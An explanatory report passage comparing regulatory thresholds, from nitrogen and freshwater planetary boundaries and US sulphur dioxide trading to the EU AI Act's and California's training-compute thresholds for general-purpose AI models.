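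Using a threshold of 1 milligram per litre, Yu and colleagues found that nitrogen discharge to surface water in China needed to fall by 64%. With the same threshold, the researchers' model gave 71%. The similar results suggest that the model handles the movement of nitrogen fairly well, but they don't support the choice of 2.5 milligrams as the threshold. *Asymmetry of safeguarding regional air and water nitrogen boundaries in China*, which sets limits county by county, also uses 1 milligram. A stricter threshold would reduce the permitted surplus wherever surface water sets the limit.

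In a more detailed European model, farms in the European Union needed to cut their nitrogen use by 52%, compared with 60% for nearly the same area in the world model. Wim de Vries worked on both models, so they are not entirely independent.

Errors in individual cells partly cancel when the cells are added up, so the world total is more reliable than the local limits behind it. The model also spreads livestock more evenly than farmers do, which hides some of the hot spots around intensive farms. Two of the researchers, Arthur Beusen and Lex Bouwman, said the method cannot be used at the scale of the Netherlands, according to Utrecht University's *Nitrogen boundaries exceeded in many world regions*. A Dutch province would need its own measurements before telling any farmer how much nitrogen to cut.

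The conclusion that the world's nitrogen surplus is too large is much more certain. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, which builds on this kind of model, puts the global limit at 61 megatonnes, with a range of 35 to 84. The surplus in 2010 was well above the top of that range.

### Surplus and fixation are different measures

The planetary boundaries framework sets a limit on nitrogen fixation, the conversion of nitrogen from the air into forms that plants can use. People do this in fertiliser factories and by growing crops such as soybeans, whose roots host nitrogen-fixing bacteria. In 2015, Steffen and colleagues set the boundary at 62 megatonnes a year. Globaia, an organisation that visualises planetary data, puts the current level at 165 megatonnes.

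The fixation limit of 62 megatonnes and the surplus limit of 61 are close in size but apply to different quantities. Fixation is the new nitrogen entering the system, while surplus is the nitrogen that crops leave behind, including nitrogen from manure, much of which was fixed earlier. Comparing today's fixation with the surplus limit would therefore give a meaningless overshoot.

Suppose a farmer spreads factory-made fertiliser containing 100 kilograms of nitrogen and the crop takes up 50. Fixation is 100 kilograms and the surplus is 50. If better timing raises the crop's uptake to 75, the surplus halves, but fixation stays at 100. Measured against a fixation limit, there would be no progress, even though the local rivers are cleaner.

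Nitrogen surplus is a better control variable for local pollution than fixation because it is closer to the damage. Fixation is easier to count, since a few hundred factories produce much of the world's fertiliser. Limiting it can control how much new nitrogen enters the whole system, but not which fields receive it.

Local limits can help reduce a global harm. Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues set no threshold for nitrous oxide because a safe amount depends heavily on what happens to other greenhouse gases. But they estimated that meeting all three local thresholds would cut farming's nitrous oxide emissions by 55%.

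### From a volume of water to a share of the land

In 2009, Rockström and colleagues proposed the first freshwater boundary, a global limit of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year on the water people consume from rivers, lakes and groundwater. They estimated actual consumption at 2,600. Water counts as consumed if people don't return it to the river, mainly because it evaporates from irrigated fields. By this measure, the world was well within the limit, although billions of people already lived with water scarcity.

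In 2013, Gerten and colleagues instead estimated how much water each river needs to keep its ecosystems working, treated the rest as available for people, and added up those amounts. This gave a global limit between 1,100 and 4,500 cubic kilometres. Consumption of 2,600 falls inside that range, so water use that looked safe in 2009 might already have been too high.

In 2015, Steffen and colleagues added river-basin limits, which cap withdrawals at 25% of a river's average monthly flow in months of low flow and 55% in months of high flow. These limits protect a river in the dry season, when it might seem to have water to spare if judged by its annual total. The group kept 4,000 cubic kilometres as its global boundary and did not explain how it related to the basin limits.

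The current version, which Richardson and colleagues used in 2023, replaced the volume with the share of the world's land that is unusually dry or wet. It covers "blue" water, the flow in rivers, and "green" water, the soil moisture that plants can reach. For each grid cell, researchers work out the normal range of flow and soil moisture before industrialisation, leaving out the most extreme 5% at either end. A cell counts towards the share if it lies outside its own normal range.

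Even on an undisturbed planet, about 10% of the land would be outside the normal range at any time, because the range excludes 10% of the historical record. The boundary is the upper limit of that share's variation before industrialisation.

| Version | Measure | Boundary | Level reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | World water consumption | 4,000 km³ a year | 2,600 km³ |
| 2015 | The same, plus withdrawals in each basin | 4,000 km³, plus 25–55% of monthly flow | 2,600 km³; basins vary |
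| 2023, blue water | Land with unusual river flow | 10.2% | 18.2% |
| 2023, green water | Land with unusual soil moisture | 11.1% | 15.8% |

Globaia displays more recent readings of 22.6% for blue water and 22.0% for green water. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Freshwater change* describes the affected area as about double its pre-industrial size, which puts the earlier share at around 11%, just below the boundary. Researchers have updated the estimates since 2023, so part of the increase may come from the new calculation. Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* that the 2026 edition of the Planetary Health Check places fresh water in the zone of increasing risk and nitrogen in the high-risk zone.

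Fresh water thus went from safe to unsafe largely because scientists changed what they measured, as they had with land, although the new measure is an improvement.

### What a count of places can still hide

Counting the places where water has left its normal range avoids one problem with adding up global water use. Under the 2009 limit, an unused cubic kilometre in Canada could offset an extra one taken from a dry river in India, and the total would not show the damage. The count compares each place with its own past, so it includes the Indian river as soon as the river leaves its normal range.

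In this count, an improvement in one place can still offset a loss in another. If one cell in Canada returns to normal while an equally large cell in India leaves its range, the world score doesn't change. All departures also count equally, however severe they are. If 20 of 100 equal cells are slightly wetter than usual, the score is 20%, the same as if those 20 cells had dried up completely. The score doesn't include how many people or rare species depend on those cells.

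A departure from past conditions is also not a measure of harm. Some ecosystems can adapt to a wetter climate, while others may already be in trouble because of pollution or dams, even when conditions are within the normal range.

The causes and directions of change also differ between regions. *Regionally divergent drivers behind transgressions of the freshwater change planetary boundary* (Virkki, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of 1901 to 2019 to separate the effects of climate change from those of land and water use. Unusually dry and wet conditions have become about twice as frequent since the early 20th century, according to Rural 21's report on the study, *Human activities accelerate changes in the freshwater cycle*. Many tropical and subtropical regions are becoming drier, while the far north has more unusually wet periods.

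Climate change was the main cause worldwide, but farming and water withdrawals made dry conditions worse. In parts of India and Central Asia, climate change may have added a little water in some seasons, but people's use of land and water more than cancelled the gain. A ban on pumping might therefore help a river in India but not a flooded valley in the far north, although both places raise the same global score.

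These weaknesses matter less if governments use the count as a warning rather than a cap and look at the map behind it before acting.

### The case against a global water limit

The hydrologist Maik Heistermann argued against a global water limit in *A planetary boundary on freshwater use is misleading* (2017), before the boundary took its present form. He argued that the effects of taking too much water normally stay within one river basin. Some exceptions, such as the drying of the Aral Sea, affect a wider region. But even a collapse of that size doesn't push the whole planet out of its stable state.

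He accepted that the atmosphere could connect distant basins, since water that evaporates from land falls as rain elsewhere. There is credible evidence that large-scale deforestation could disrupt this process, but the evidence on water use is much less clear. Some studies found that irrigation increases rainfall downwind, while others found that it reduces rainfall locally by cooling the ground. One simulation in West Africa found that irrigation doubled rainfall upstream in the Niger basin. None of the studies showed how water consumption could cause a region's water cycle to collapse.

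The scientists behind the boundary pointed to abrupt drying in the Sahel and the possible loss of the Amazon rainforest. Heistermann replied that water consumption was not the driving force in any of the studies they cited. He also found no evidence that the 2015 basin limits mark the point where a river's ecosystem changes abruptly, let alone that such changes add up to a planetary one.

His main practical worry was offsetting. If water use is treated as a global problem, a company can drain one basin and claim to have made up for it by saving water in another. He gave the example of Coca-Cola, which announced in 2015 that it was close to replenishing all the water it used, through conservation projects around the world. A project in a wet region doesn't help people near a bottling plant in a dry one, and offsetting a data centre's cooling water in another basin wouldn't help people near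 the data centre.

Heistermann also rejected the argument that a global limit is a sensible precaution while the evidence is incomplete. People in dry regions already suffer from water scarcity, so they have enough reason to act without the threat of a hypothetical planetary collapse.

In the online discussion of the article, Johan Rockström replied that the boundary "has nothing to do with human water use" and concerns how far the global water cycle may shift. Heistermann answered that the boundary should then measure such a shift directly and be backed by an explanation of how the shift would endanger the planet. The present version meets the first demand by measuring changes in river flow and soil moisture. It only partly meets the second, because the link from those changes to the stability of the whole planet is still uncertain.

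Heistermann's objection to offsetting is strong, and it applies to any world total for a local resource. His argument is weaker against a global indicator that nobody uses to grant permission. A map of disturbed rivers can help governments notice a common cause, such as climate change, that no basin authority would find by looking only at its own river.

### Combining global shares with local limits

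In 2020, *Integrating the Water Planetary Boundary With Water Management*, by Zipper, Jaramillo and colleagues, offered a way to keep the global boundary. Fernando Jaramillo and his co-author Dieter Gerten had taken part in the discussion of Heistermann's article. The team agreed that no institution manages water for the whole planet, so any global limit has to be translated for the people who manage rivers, cities or companies. Their method calculates two limits for each river, city or company and then reconciles them.

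The first limit is a fair share of the global boundary. Researchers allocate part of the boundary to a basin, country or company and compare that share with actual use. They usually set a country's share by population and often set a company's by market share. They must also decide whether to count the water used abroad to produce a country's imports.

If the world limit is 4,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, an equal share for each of 8 billion people is 500 cubic metres, and a basin with 10 million people would receive 5 cubic kilometres. Gerten and colleagues calculated a range for the limit that would give the same basin anywhere from 1.4 to 5.6 cubic kilometres. A manager can hardly plan a reservoir around such an uncertain number, even if everyone agrees that equal shares are fair.

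The second limit is local. Researchers study how rivers, groundwater, soil and ecosystems interact in one place and ask what would keep them stable. Zipper and colleagues illustrate this with the Ciénaga Grande de Santa Marta, a degraded wetland in Colombia. They acknowledge that managers must act well before using up their global share if the local system would reach its limit first.

They also wanted to replace the single volume of water with six boundaries, following a proposal by Gleeson and colleagues. Two cover water in the atmosphere, and the other four cover soil moisture, surface water, groundwater and ice. This helps because each kind of water affects other places differently. Melting ice raises the sea everywhere, while evaporation affects rain downwind. One suggested measure for surface water is the number of basins whose rivers keep enough water, which also counts local successes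 and failures.

The method addresses Heistermann's complaint that a global limit ignores local conditions, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence that a basin's water use matters to the planet. That evidence is needed whenever a basin's share of the global limit is stricter than its local limit.

### What the manager of one river basin would learn

Suppose that the basin with 10 million people consumes 3 cubic kilometres of water a year, but its river and groundwater can lose only 2 without lasting damage. The original world limit would not help its manager. An equal share of that limit, 5 cubic kilometres, would be worse because it would wrongly imply that the basin had water to spare. The latest indicator would show whether the river has left its historical range, but the manager would still have to find out whether climate change, land use or pumping was responsible.

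Heistermann would tell the manager to ignore the global limit and work out with the people affected how to reduce consumption by 1 cubic kilometre, without counting savings made in other basins. Zipper and colleagues would have the manager calculate both limits, but the local one is stricter here, so the cut would be the same. They would also recommend looking beyond the basin, since clearing forests upwind could reduce its rainfall.

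The two approaches disagree about a wetter basin with the same population that consumes 8 cubic kilometres and could safely consume 20. An equal share would require its users to cut back to 5, whereas Heistermann would see no reason to. On present evidence he is right, because the saving would not add water to any other river. If irrigation or forest clearing in the basin changes the rain elsewhere, its manager should negotiate with the people downwind about that effect. An equal share of a world total would be a poor guide to what they need.

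## Sulphur dioxide trading under one national cap

In the 1990s, the United States set a legally binding national cap on sulphur dioxide from its power stations, whereas no government enforces the planetary boundaries for nitrogen or water. Companies could trade permits across the whole country, even though the harm from each ton depends on where the plant is and who lives downwind. Emissions fell substantially, but trading also moved some of the remaining pollution from the thinly populated West to the crowded East, where it did slightly more harm.

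### How the market worked

When power stations burn coal, the sulphur in it turns into sulphur dioxide. This gas causes acid rain, which damages soils, forests and lakes. It also forms fine particles in the air, which raise death rates among the people who breathe them.

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to halve power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions from their 1980 level. Each generating unit received a yearly number of allowances, and its owner needed one for every ton the unit emitted. Owners could sell spare allowances, buy more from anyone in the country or save them for later years, but not borrow from future years. The allowances added up to a long-run cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Unlike a uniform trigger, this cap limited aggregate emissions, because one plant could only emit more if another emitted less or someone had saved allowances earlier.

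*The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's two phases. From 1995 to 1999, the program covered the 263 most polluting units. From 2000, it covered every unit above 25 megawatts, including about 1,100 that burned coal. In the second phase, a unit's allowances equalled 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units (a measure of heat) in the fuel it had burned each year in the mid-1980s.

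A unit that burns enough coal for 10 million of these heat units a year, as it did in the 1980s, receives 6,000 allowances. If its coal gives off 2.4 pounds of sulphur dioxide per heat unit, it emits 12,000 tons and is 6,000 allowances short. The owner can switch to coal with less sulphur, install a scrubber (equipment that removes most of the sulphur from the smoke) or buy the missing allowances. In 2002 an allowance cost about $160. The scrubbers that some older plants had installed since 1995 cost $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, so those plants would have saved money by buying allowances instead.

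The cheapest emission cuts were mostly in the West, because low-sulphur coal comes mainly from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana. Chan and colleagues estimated that Midwestern plants could buy this coal for an average of 97 cents per heat unit, compared with 116 cents for high-sulphur coal from northern Appalachia. In the Northeast, which is further from the western mines, low-sulphur coal cost 135 cents and high-sulphur coal 112. Many eastern plants therefore had good reason to keep burning high-sulphur coal and buy allowances from the West.

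### Why every ton counted the same

The program treated a ton of sulphur dioxide emitted in Oregon the same as a ton emitted in Pennsylvania, which amounts to giving every source the same coefficients in the formula for harm by place.

Congress was trying to stop acid rain, and researchers only established in the late 1990s how much the program benefited people's health. This explains why the rules didn't count the people downwind of each plant, but it only partly explains why they ignored location, since acid rain also does more damage in some places than in others.

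Regulators also lacked estimates of the damage from each source. The economists Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn, who later produced such estimates, explain this in an article for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. They add that splitting the country into separate markets would have left few buyers and sellers in each, making prices easier to manipulate. With identical allowances, the whole country could trade in one market at one price.

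### The fall in emissions

In the first phase, power stations emitted far less than the law allowed, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that used government compliance reports. Owners saved many of the unused allowances and used them later. As a result, emissions in 2002 were above the long-run cap, at 10.2 million tons, though still roughly 40% below the 1980 level. A cap that lets companies save allowances limits total emissions over many years but doesn't guarantee a maximum for any single year.

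A rule without trading could have cut total emissions by the same amount, so researchers can't tell from the fall in emissions whether trading was a good idea. To isolate the effect of trading, they have to keep the number of tons the same and change only where plants emit them.

### The same tons in different places

Chan and colleagues did this for 2002. They used a model that estimates how much one ton of emissions from each plant adds to the fine particles in each county. They combined these estimates with each county's population and its residents' risk of dying from the extra particles, and valued each death at $6 million in 2000 prices. They then compared actual emissions with two hypothetical alternatives.

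| Alternative to trading | Plants compared | Emissions in both cases | Health damage with trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit emits only what its own allowances cover, including saved ones | All plants in the program | 10.2 million tons | $2.1 billion higher (1.8%), with 386 more deaths |
| Every unit meets the same maximum emission rate | 761 older coal-fired units | About 7.1 million tons | $170 million lower (0.2%), with 25 fewer deaths |

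The results differ because the alternatives move pollution differently. A uniform emission rate would have made the dirtiest older coal units cut back while letting cleaner ones emit more. Both kinds of unit were near large populations, so this shift would have made little difference to health. The no-trade case also removes the flow of allowances to the older coal units from newer coal plants and plants that burned other fuels. Many sellers were in sparsely populated areas west of the Mississippi, and most buyers were in the Midwest and East.

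The $2.1 billion loss depends on the assumptions. It falls to $750 million if each death is valued at $2 million, and rises to $3.4 billion if fine particles are as deadly as some other research suggests. Trading increased the damage under every set of assumptions. In most counties where damage rose, the increase was between 1 and 5%, but it was 5 to 10% in most of Maryland, northern Virginia and much of Pennsylvania, and above 10% in a few West Virginia counties.

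Trading also saved the 761 older units about $200 million compared with a uniform emission rate, or 20% of what they spent on complying. Economists had predicted yearly savings of $784 million to $1.92 billion once the program was fully running. The $200 million is a minimum because it leaves out the benefit of saving allowances for later, and the limit in 2002 was looser than the long-run cap. The $200 million and the $2.1 billion cover different plants and different alternatives, so subtracting one from the other would not show that the program failed.

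In *The social cost of trading*, Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011) estimated that trading saved $0.7 to $2.1 billion a year. But they also found that emissions tend to do a lot of damage in places where cutting them is expensive, so they doubted that trading ton for ton was more efficient than comparable conventional rules. Compared with a uniform emission rate, however, trading had lower costs and better health outcomes, at least for the older coal plants in 2002.

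The extra damage resulted from where the coal and the people were. If the cheap low-sulphur coal had been in the East, trading would probably have moved pollution away from the cities. The extra damage was small compared with the total. If damage rises in proportion to emissions, cutting every plant's emissions by a further 2% would have more than offset it nationally, though people in Maryland would still have been worse off than without trading.

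### Trading damage instead of tons

In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) proposed keeping the market but weighting each ton by the damage it does. Their model estimates the national damage from all current emissions, then adds one ton from a single source and calculates the damage again. The difference is the damage per ton for that source. They repeated this for six pollutants and about 10,000 sources.

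Two sources may exchange allowances at a rate equal to the ratio of their damage per ton. Suppose a ton from a rural plant does $400 of damage and a ton from a plant near a city does $2,000, a ratio of five to one. Cutting a ton of emissions costs the rural plant $100 and the city plant $300.

| Trade | Rural plant | City plant | Change in damage | Change in clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ton for ton, city plant buys | 100 tons less | 100 tons more | $160,000 more | $20,000 less |
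| Five to one, city plant buys | 500 tons less | 100 tons more | None | $20,000 more |
| Five to one, rural plant buys | 500 tons more | 100 tons less | None | $20,000 less |

If the companies trade ton for ton, they save $20,000 and the public suffers $160,000 of extra damage. If the city plant must instead buy five rural tons for each extra ton it emits, it has no reason to buy. It does better by cleaning up and selling allowances to the rural plant. Total emissions then rise by 400 tons, but total damage stays the same.

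In their article for the Cato Institute, Muller and Mendelsohn report that cutting 50 tons of sulphur dioxide in Klamath County, Oregon, prevents as much damage as cutting one ton in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City. This ratio applies to pollution released near the ground. In *Efficient Pollution Regulations*, a draft of the same research, Muller and Mendelsohn (2007) estimated that a ton released at ground level in one of four large cities did 7 to 10 times as much damage as a ton from a tall chimney at a nearby power station. A regulator who used the ground-level ratios for power stations would get the exchange rates badly wrong.

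The draft also tested whether fixed ratios would be reliable. At the four sources it examined, each additional ton of sulphur dioxide, up to 10,000 tons, did about the same damage as the one before, so the exchange rate wouldn't need to change as a plant emitted more. For fine particles, the ratios hardly changed when the economists changed the value they placed on a human life. That value matters far more in deciding how low to set the national cap.

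Muller and Mendelsohn estimated that damage-based trading ratios would save between $310 million and $940 million a year in the sulphur dioxide program. The journal published a correction to the mortality rates in 2012, so these figures should be treated as approximate. They thought that setting the cap at the right level and including more sources could save many times as much. This is a strong reason to debate the size of a cap before debating trading ratios.

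Fraas and Lutter (2012), in a comment also titled *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, objected that the damage estimates for another pollutant, nitrogen oxides, are negative in many urban counties. This can happen because of how these gases react with others in the air, and it leaves a regulator without a sensible exchange rate. Fraas and Lutter concluded that estimates for individual sources weren't ready for use in regulation. Negative estimates are less of a problem for sulphur dioxide, but an error in a source's estimated damage would distort every trade that source made.

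Weighting by damage also fails to protect individual places, because it replaces a national limit on tons with a national limit on damage, and neither limits the damage in any one place. In the last row of the example, the trade adds $200,000 of damage for people near the rural plant and removes the same amount for people near the city. If the rural town already has dirty air, the trade may create a hot spot. Muller and Mendelsohn suggested using the existing air-quality standards to prevent this.

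### Hot spots and California's carbon market

California began a similar market for greenhouse gases in 2013. A single cap suits carbon dioxide, but refineries and factories that burn fuel also release fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm people nearby. If a refinery buys allowances instead of burning less fuel, its neighbours are still exposed to as much of this pollution. Campaigners feared that the market would leave poor and minority neighbourhoods worse off.

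*Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, 2018) compared average emissions from regulated facilities in California in 2011–12, before trading began, with those in 2013–15. Greenhouse gas emissions within the state rose at 52% of the facilities. Slightly more than half also emitted more fine particles, although fewer than half emitted more nitrogen or sulphur oxides. The program's reported overall reduction came mainly from companies importing less electricity from carbon-intensive sources outside California.

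The study also compared neighbourhoods within 2.5 miles of a facility. California classed 31% of them as disadvantaged where greenhouse gas emissions had fallen, and 54% where both greenhouse gases and fine particles had risen. Companies could meet up to 8% of their obligations with offsets, credits for reductions elsewhere, such as in forestry. About three-quarters of the offsets they used in 2013–14 came from outside the state and so did nothing to improve air quality near their plants.

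Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. The market covered facilities that had emitted at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases in any year from 2009 to 2012, but smaller facilities also had to report their emissions. The two economists could therefore compare regulated and unregulated facilities before and after 2013. They estimated that the market cut regulated facilities' emissions of greenhouse gases, particles and nitrogen oxides by 3 to 9% a year between 2012 and 2017.

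To find out who benefited, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng used a model of wind, weather and terrain to trace where the pollution went. The gap in pollution between disadvantaged areas and the rest of the state had been widening before 2013. In a later version of the paper, they estimate that the market then narrowed the gap in pollution from these facilities by 6 to 10% a year. In the earlier version, they found that the gap narrowed most in the Central Valley but widened in a few disadvantaged parts of Los Angeles County.

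| | Cushing and colleagues | Hernandez-Cortes and Meng |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2011–2015 | 2008–2017 |
| Facilities | Regulated facilities, including refineries and power plants | Industrial facilities, excluding refineries and power plants |
| Compared with | The same facilities before trading | Unregulated facilities, before and after trading |
| People affected | Those living within 2.5 miles | Those in the path of the pollution according to a dispersal model |

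Both results can be true because they use different baselines. Suppose that a cement plant would have increased its emissions by 10% as construction picked up, but increased them by only 6% because it had to pay for allowances. The people next door would have more pollution than before, which Cushing and colleagues would count as an increase, but less than they would have had without the market, which Hernandez-Cortes and Meng would count as a reduction caused by the market.

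The comparison with unregulated facilities is better evidence of the market's effect on ordinary factories, but it depends on a strong assumption. The regulated facilities were larger and their emissions were already following a different trend, which the economists assume would have continued after 2013. The years before 2013 included a deep recession, so the trend may have been about to change anyway. The dispersal model is another advantage, because a chimney can send pollution well past the nearest homes. When the economists used circles around each facility instead of the model, their results became unstable.

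But *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing*, a later critique, points out that refineries and power plants accounted for three-quarters of the program's emissions. The economists left them out because other climate rules also affected them, which made it hard to isolate the market's effect. The critique replies that carbon markets normally operate alongside other rules, and that those rules should have reduced emissions further. It describes five refineries and gas-fired power plants where carbon emissions rose and where people of colour made up 58 to 88% of the surrounding population. Emissions of at least one major local pollutant also rose at all five.

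There is therefore little evidence that carbon trading widens pollution gaps for most factories, but the question remains open for the largest sources. The market also did not guarantee any neighbourhood cleaner air.

### Local standards beneath the national cap

In the sulphur dioxide program, a plant had to hold enough allowances and also meet its state and local emission limits, however many allowances it held. The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires states to keep the air in every county within national air-quality standards. To do this, states set emission limits for individual plants, some of them stricter than the 1.2 pounds on which the national allowances were based. In modelling how plants comply, Chan and colleagues ruled out any type of coal that would break a unit's state or local limit.

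The local limits made a difference in some places. If plants in southern California had emitted as much as their original allowances permitted, the region would have had more pollution than it did with trading, but state rules would probably have prevented this. Limits were also tighter on average in the Mid-Atlantic states than in parts of the Midwest and South, and they would have restrained some Mid-Atlantic plants if a uniform national rate had replaced trading.

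However, the local limits didn't prevent pollution from shifting to the East. In the vast majority of counties, trading added less than $5 million of damage, and fine particles generally rose by less than half a microgram per cubic metre. Increases this small can do a lot of harm across a large population without pushing any county over its limit. Local standards are much better at preventing severe hot spots than at limiting damage spread thinly over many places.

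Local air quality standards offer weak protection against pollution from other states. A tall chimney can help a plant meet the standard nearby by sending its smoke further away, much as the particulates in the Baltimore simulation blew out to sea. State officials have less reason to worry about people downwind in another state than about their own residents.

A local limit can move pollution elsewhere if the national cap stays the same. Federal law required coal plants built after 1970 to be fairly clean, but the program still gave them allowances based on 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per heat unit. In 2002 these plants received allowances for 2.73 million tons and emitted 2.31 million. Their owners could sell or save the remaining 420,000 allowances, so older and dirtier plants could emit more. The government would have had to withdraw the spare allowances to turn a local cut into a national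 one.

The second layer was still worth having because the national cap did not limit pollution in any one county. The system also needed a regional limit covering the area across which the pollution travels. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed one for 27 eastern states and the District of Columbia, to cut sulphur dioxide emissions 57% below the level under the Acid Rain Program. A federal court ruled that its system of regional caps was fundamentally flawed, but left the rule in place until the agency could replace it.

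## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The sulphur dioxide program capped a national total and left local air quality to other rules. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States instead each use a uniform training-compute threshold to trigger their requirements. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York.

Training compute is a sensible way to decide early which models to examine more closely. It is a much worse guide to how much harm a model will do, and it does not indicate where the harm will occur. European law therefore also lists other criteria, including the number of users, which researchers have proposed using as a second trigger.

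### The European rule

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

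Legislators probably chose the threshold to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The threshold isn't based on an estimate of where harm begins and, unlike the planetary boundaries, has no zone of uncertainty.

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. As a rule of thumb, these duties start at 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models that can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the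 model against theft and attack.

*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification.

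The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. In deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model
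- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results on tests of capability, including how autonomous and adaptable it is
- its effect on the European market through its reach, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
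- the number of registered end users.

The figure of 10,000 is the only number in the list. Reaching it doesn't automatically classify the model, and the law doesn't specify how much weight each criterion should have. So although a developer can calculate in advance whether its model will cross the compute threshold, it can only guess whether the Commission will designate a model below it.

### How companies count the operations

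A company can estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time they run and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed.

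The other method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. The factor is six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It runs 12,000 A100 chips for ten weeks and estimates that they achieve 40% of their top speed.

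| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 12,000 chips × 10 weeks × 1.9 × 10^20 × 0.4 | 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Model | 6 × 150 billion × 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

Both results are slightly below the European threshold. If the chips had achieved 45% of their top speed, the hardware method would give about 10.3 × 10^24, slightly above the threshold.

The result also depends on which operations count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on further examples. Heim and Koessler report that this usually adds about 1% to the compute, but added about 14% in one unusually large case, which would be enough to take the invented model over the threshold. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage that helps interpret the law) counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data if they happen before release.

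Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that other companies may fine-tune a model many times after its developer has finished with it. This approach is simpler, but it has become less suitable because, as Erben and colleagues point out, gains in capability used to come mainly from pre-training and now come increasingly from other stages. They would count all compute that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

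The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers choose how they estimate training compute, provided they judge the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24. The compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so a 30% error is equivalent to roughly ten weeks of growth and matters only for the few models near the threshold.

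A false report would be a bigger problem than an imprecise one. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report both estimates so that regulators can look for discrepancies. Regulators would also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although a clever training method would produce the same pattern. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the model, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand those records.

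### The American versions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American threshold. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the models from theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same threshold. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they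 assess and manage catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois lawmakers have also combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test.

Here is how the European and Californian rules would treat three invented companies that offer general-purpose models in both places.

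| Company | Training compute | Yearly revenue | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | Systemic-risk duties | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large AI developer | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | The same, plus a risk framework |
| Large retailer | 3 × 10^25 | $50 billion | Systemic-risk duties | None |

The revenue test spares small companies the heaviest paperwork, but revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its model. A start-up could offer a model as capable as a large developer's and may have fewer staff to spot problems.

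California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold, so its law depends more on setting the right threshold. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. In the EU, the Commission can itself change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

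### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models regulators should look at first. They base this mainly on scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting data. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when people misuse them. People are also likely to use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure could do more harm.

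Compute also has practical advantages. A company can estimate it before training starts, which gives the regulator time to prepare. The calculation takes little effort, and an outsider can check it without learning trade secrets. A company that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, the rule mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

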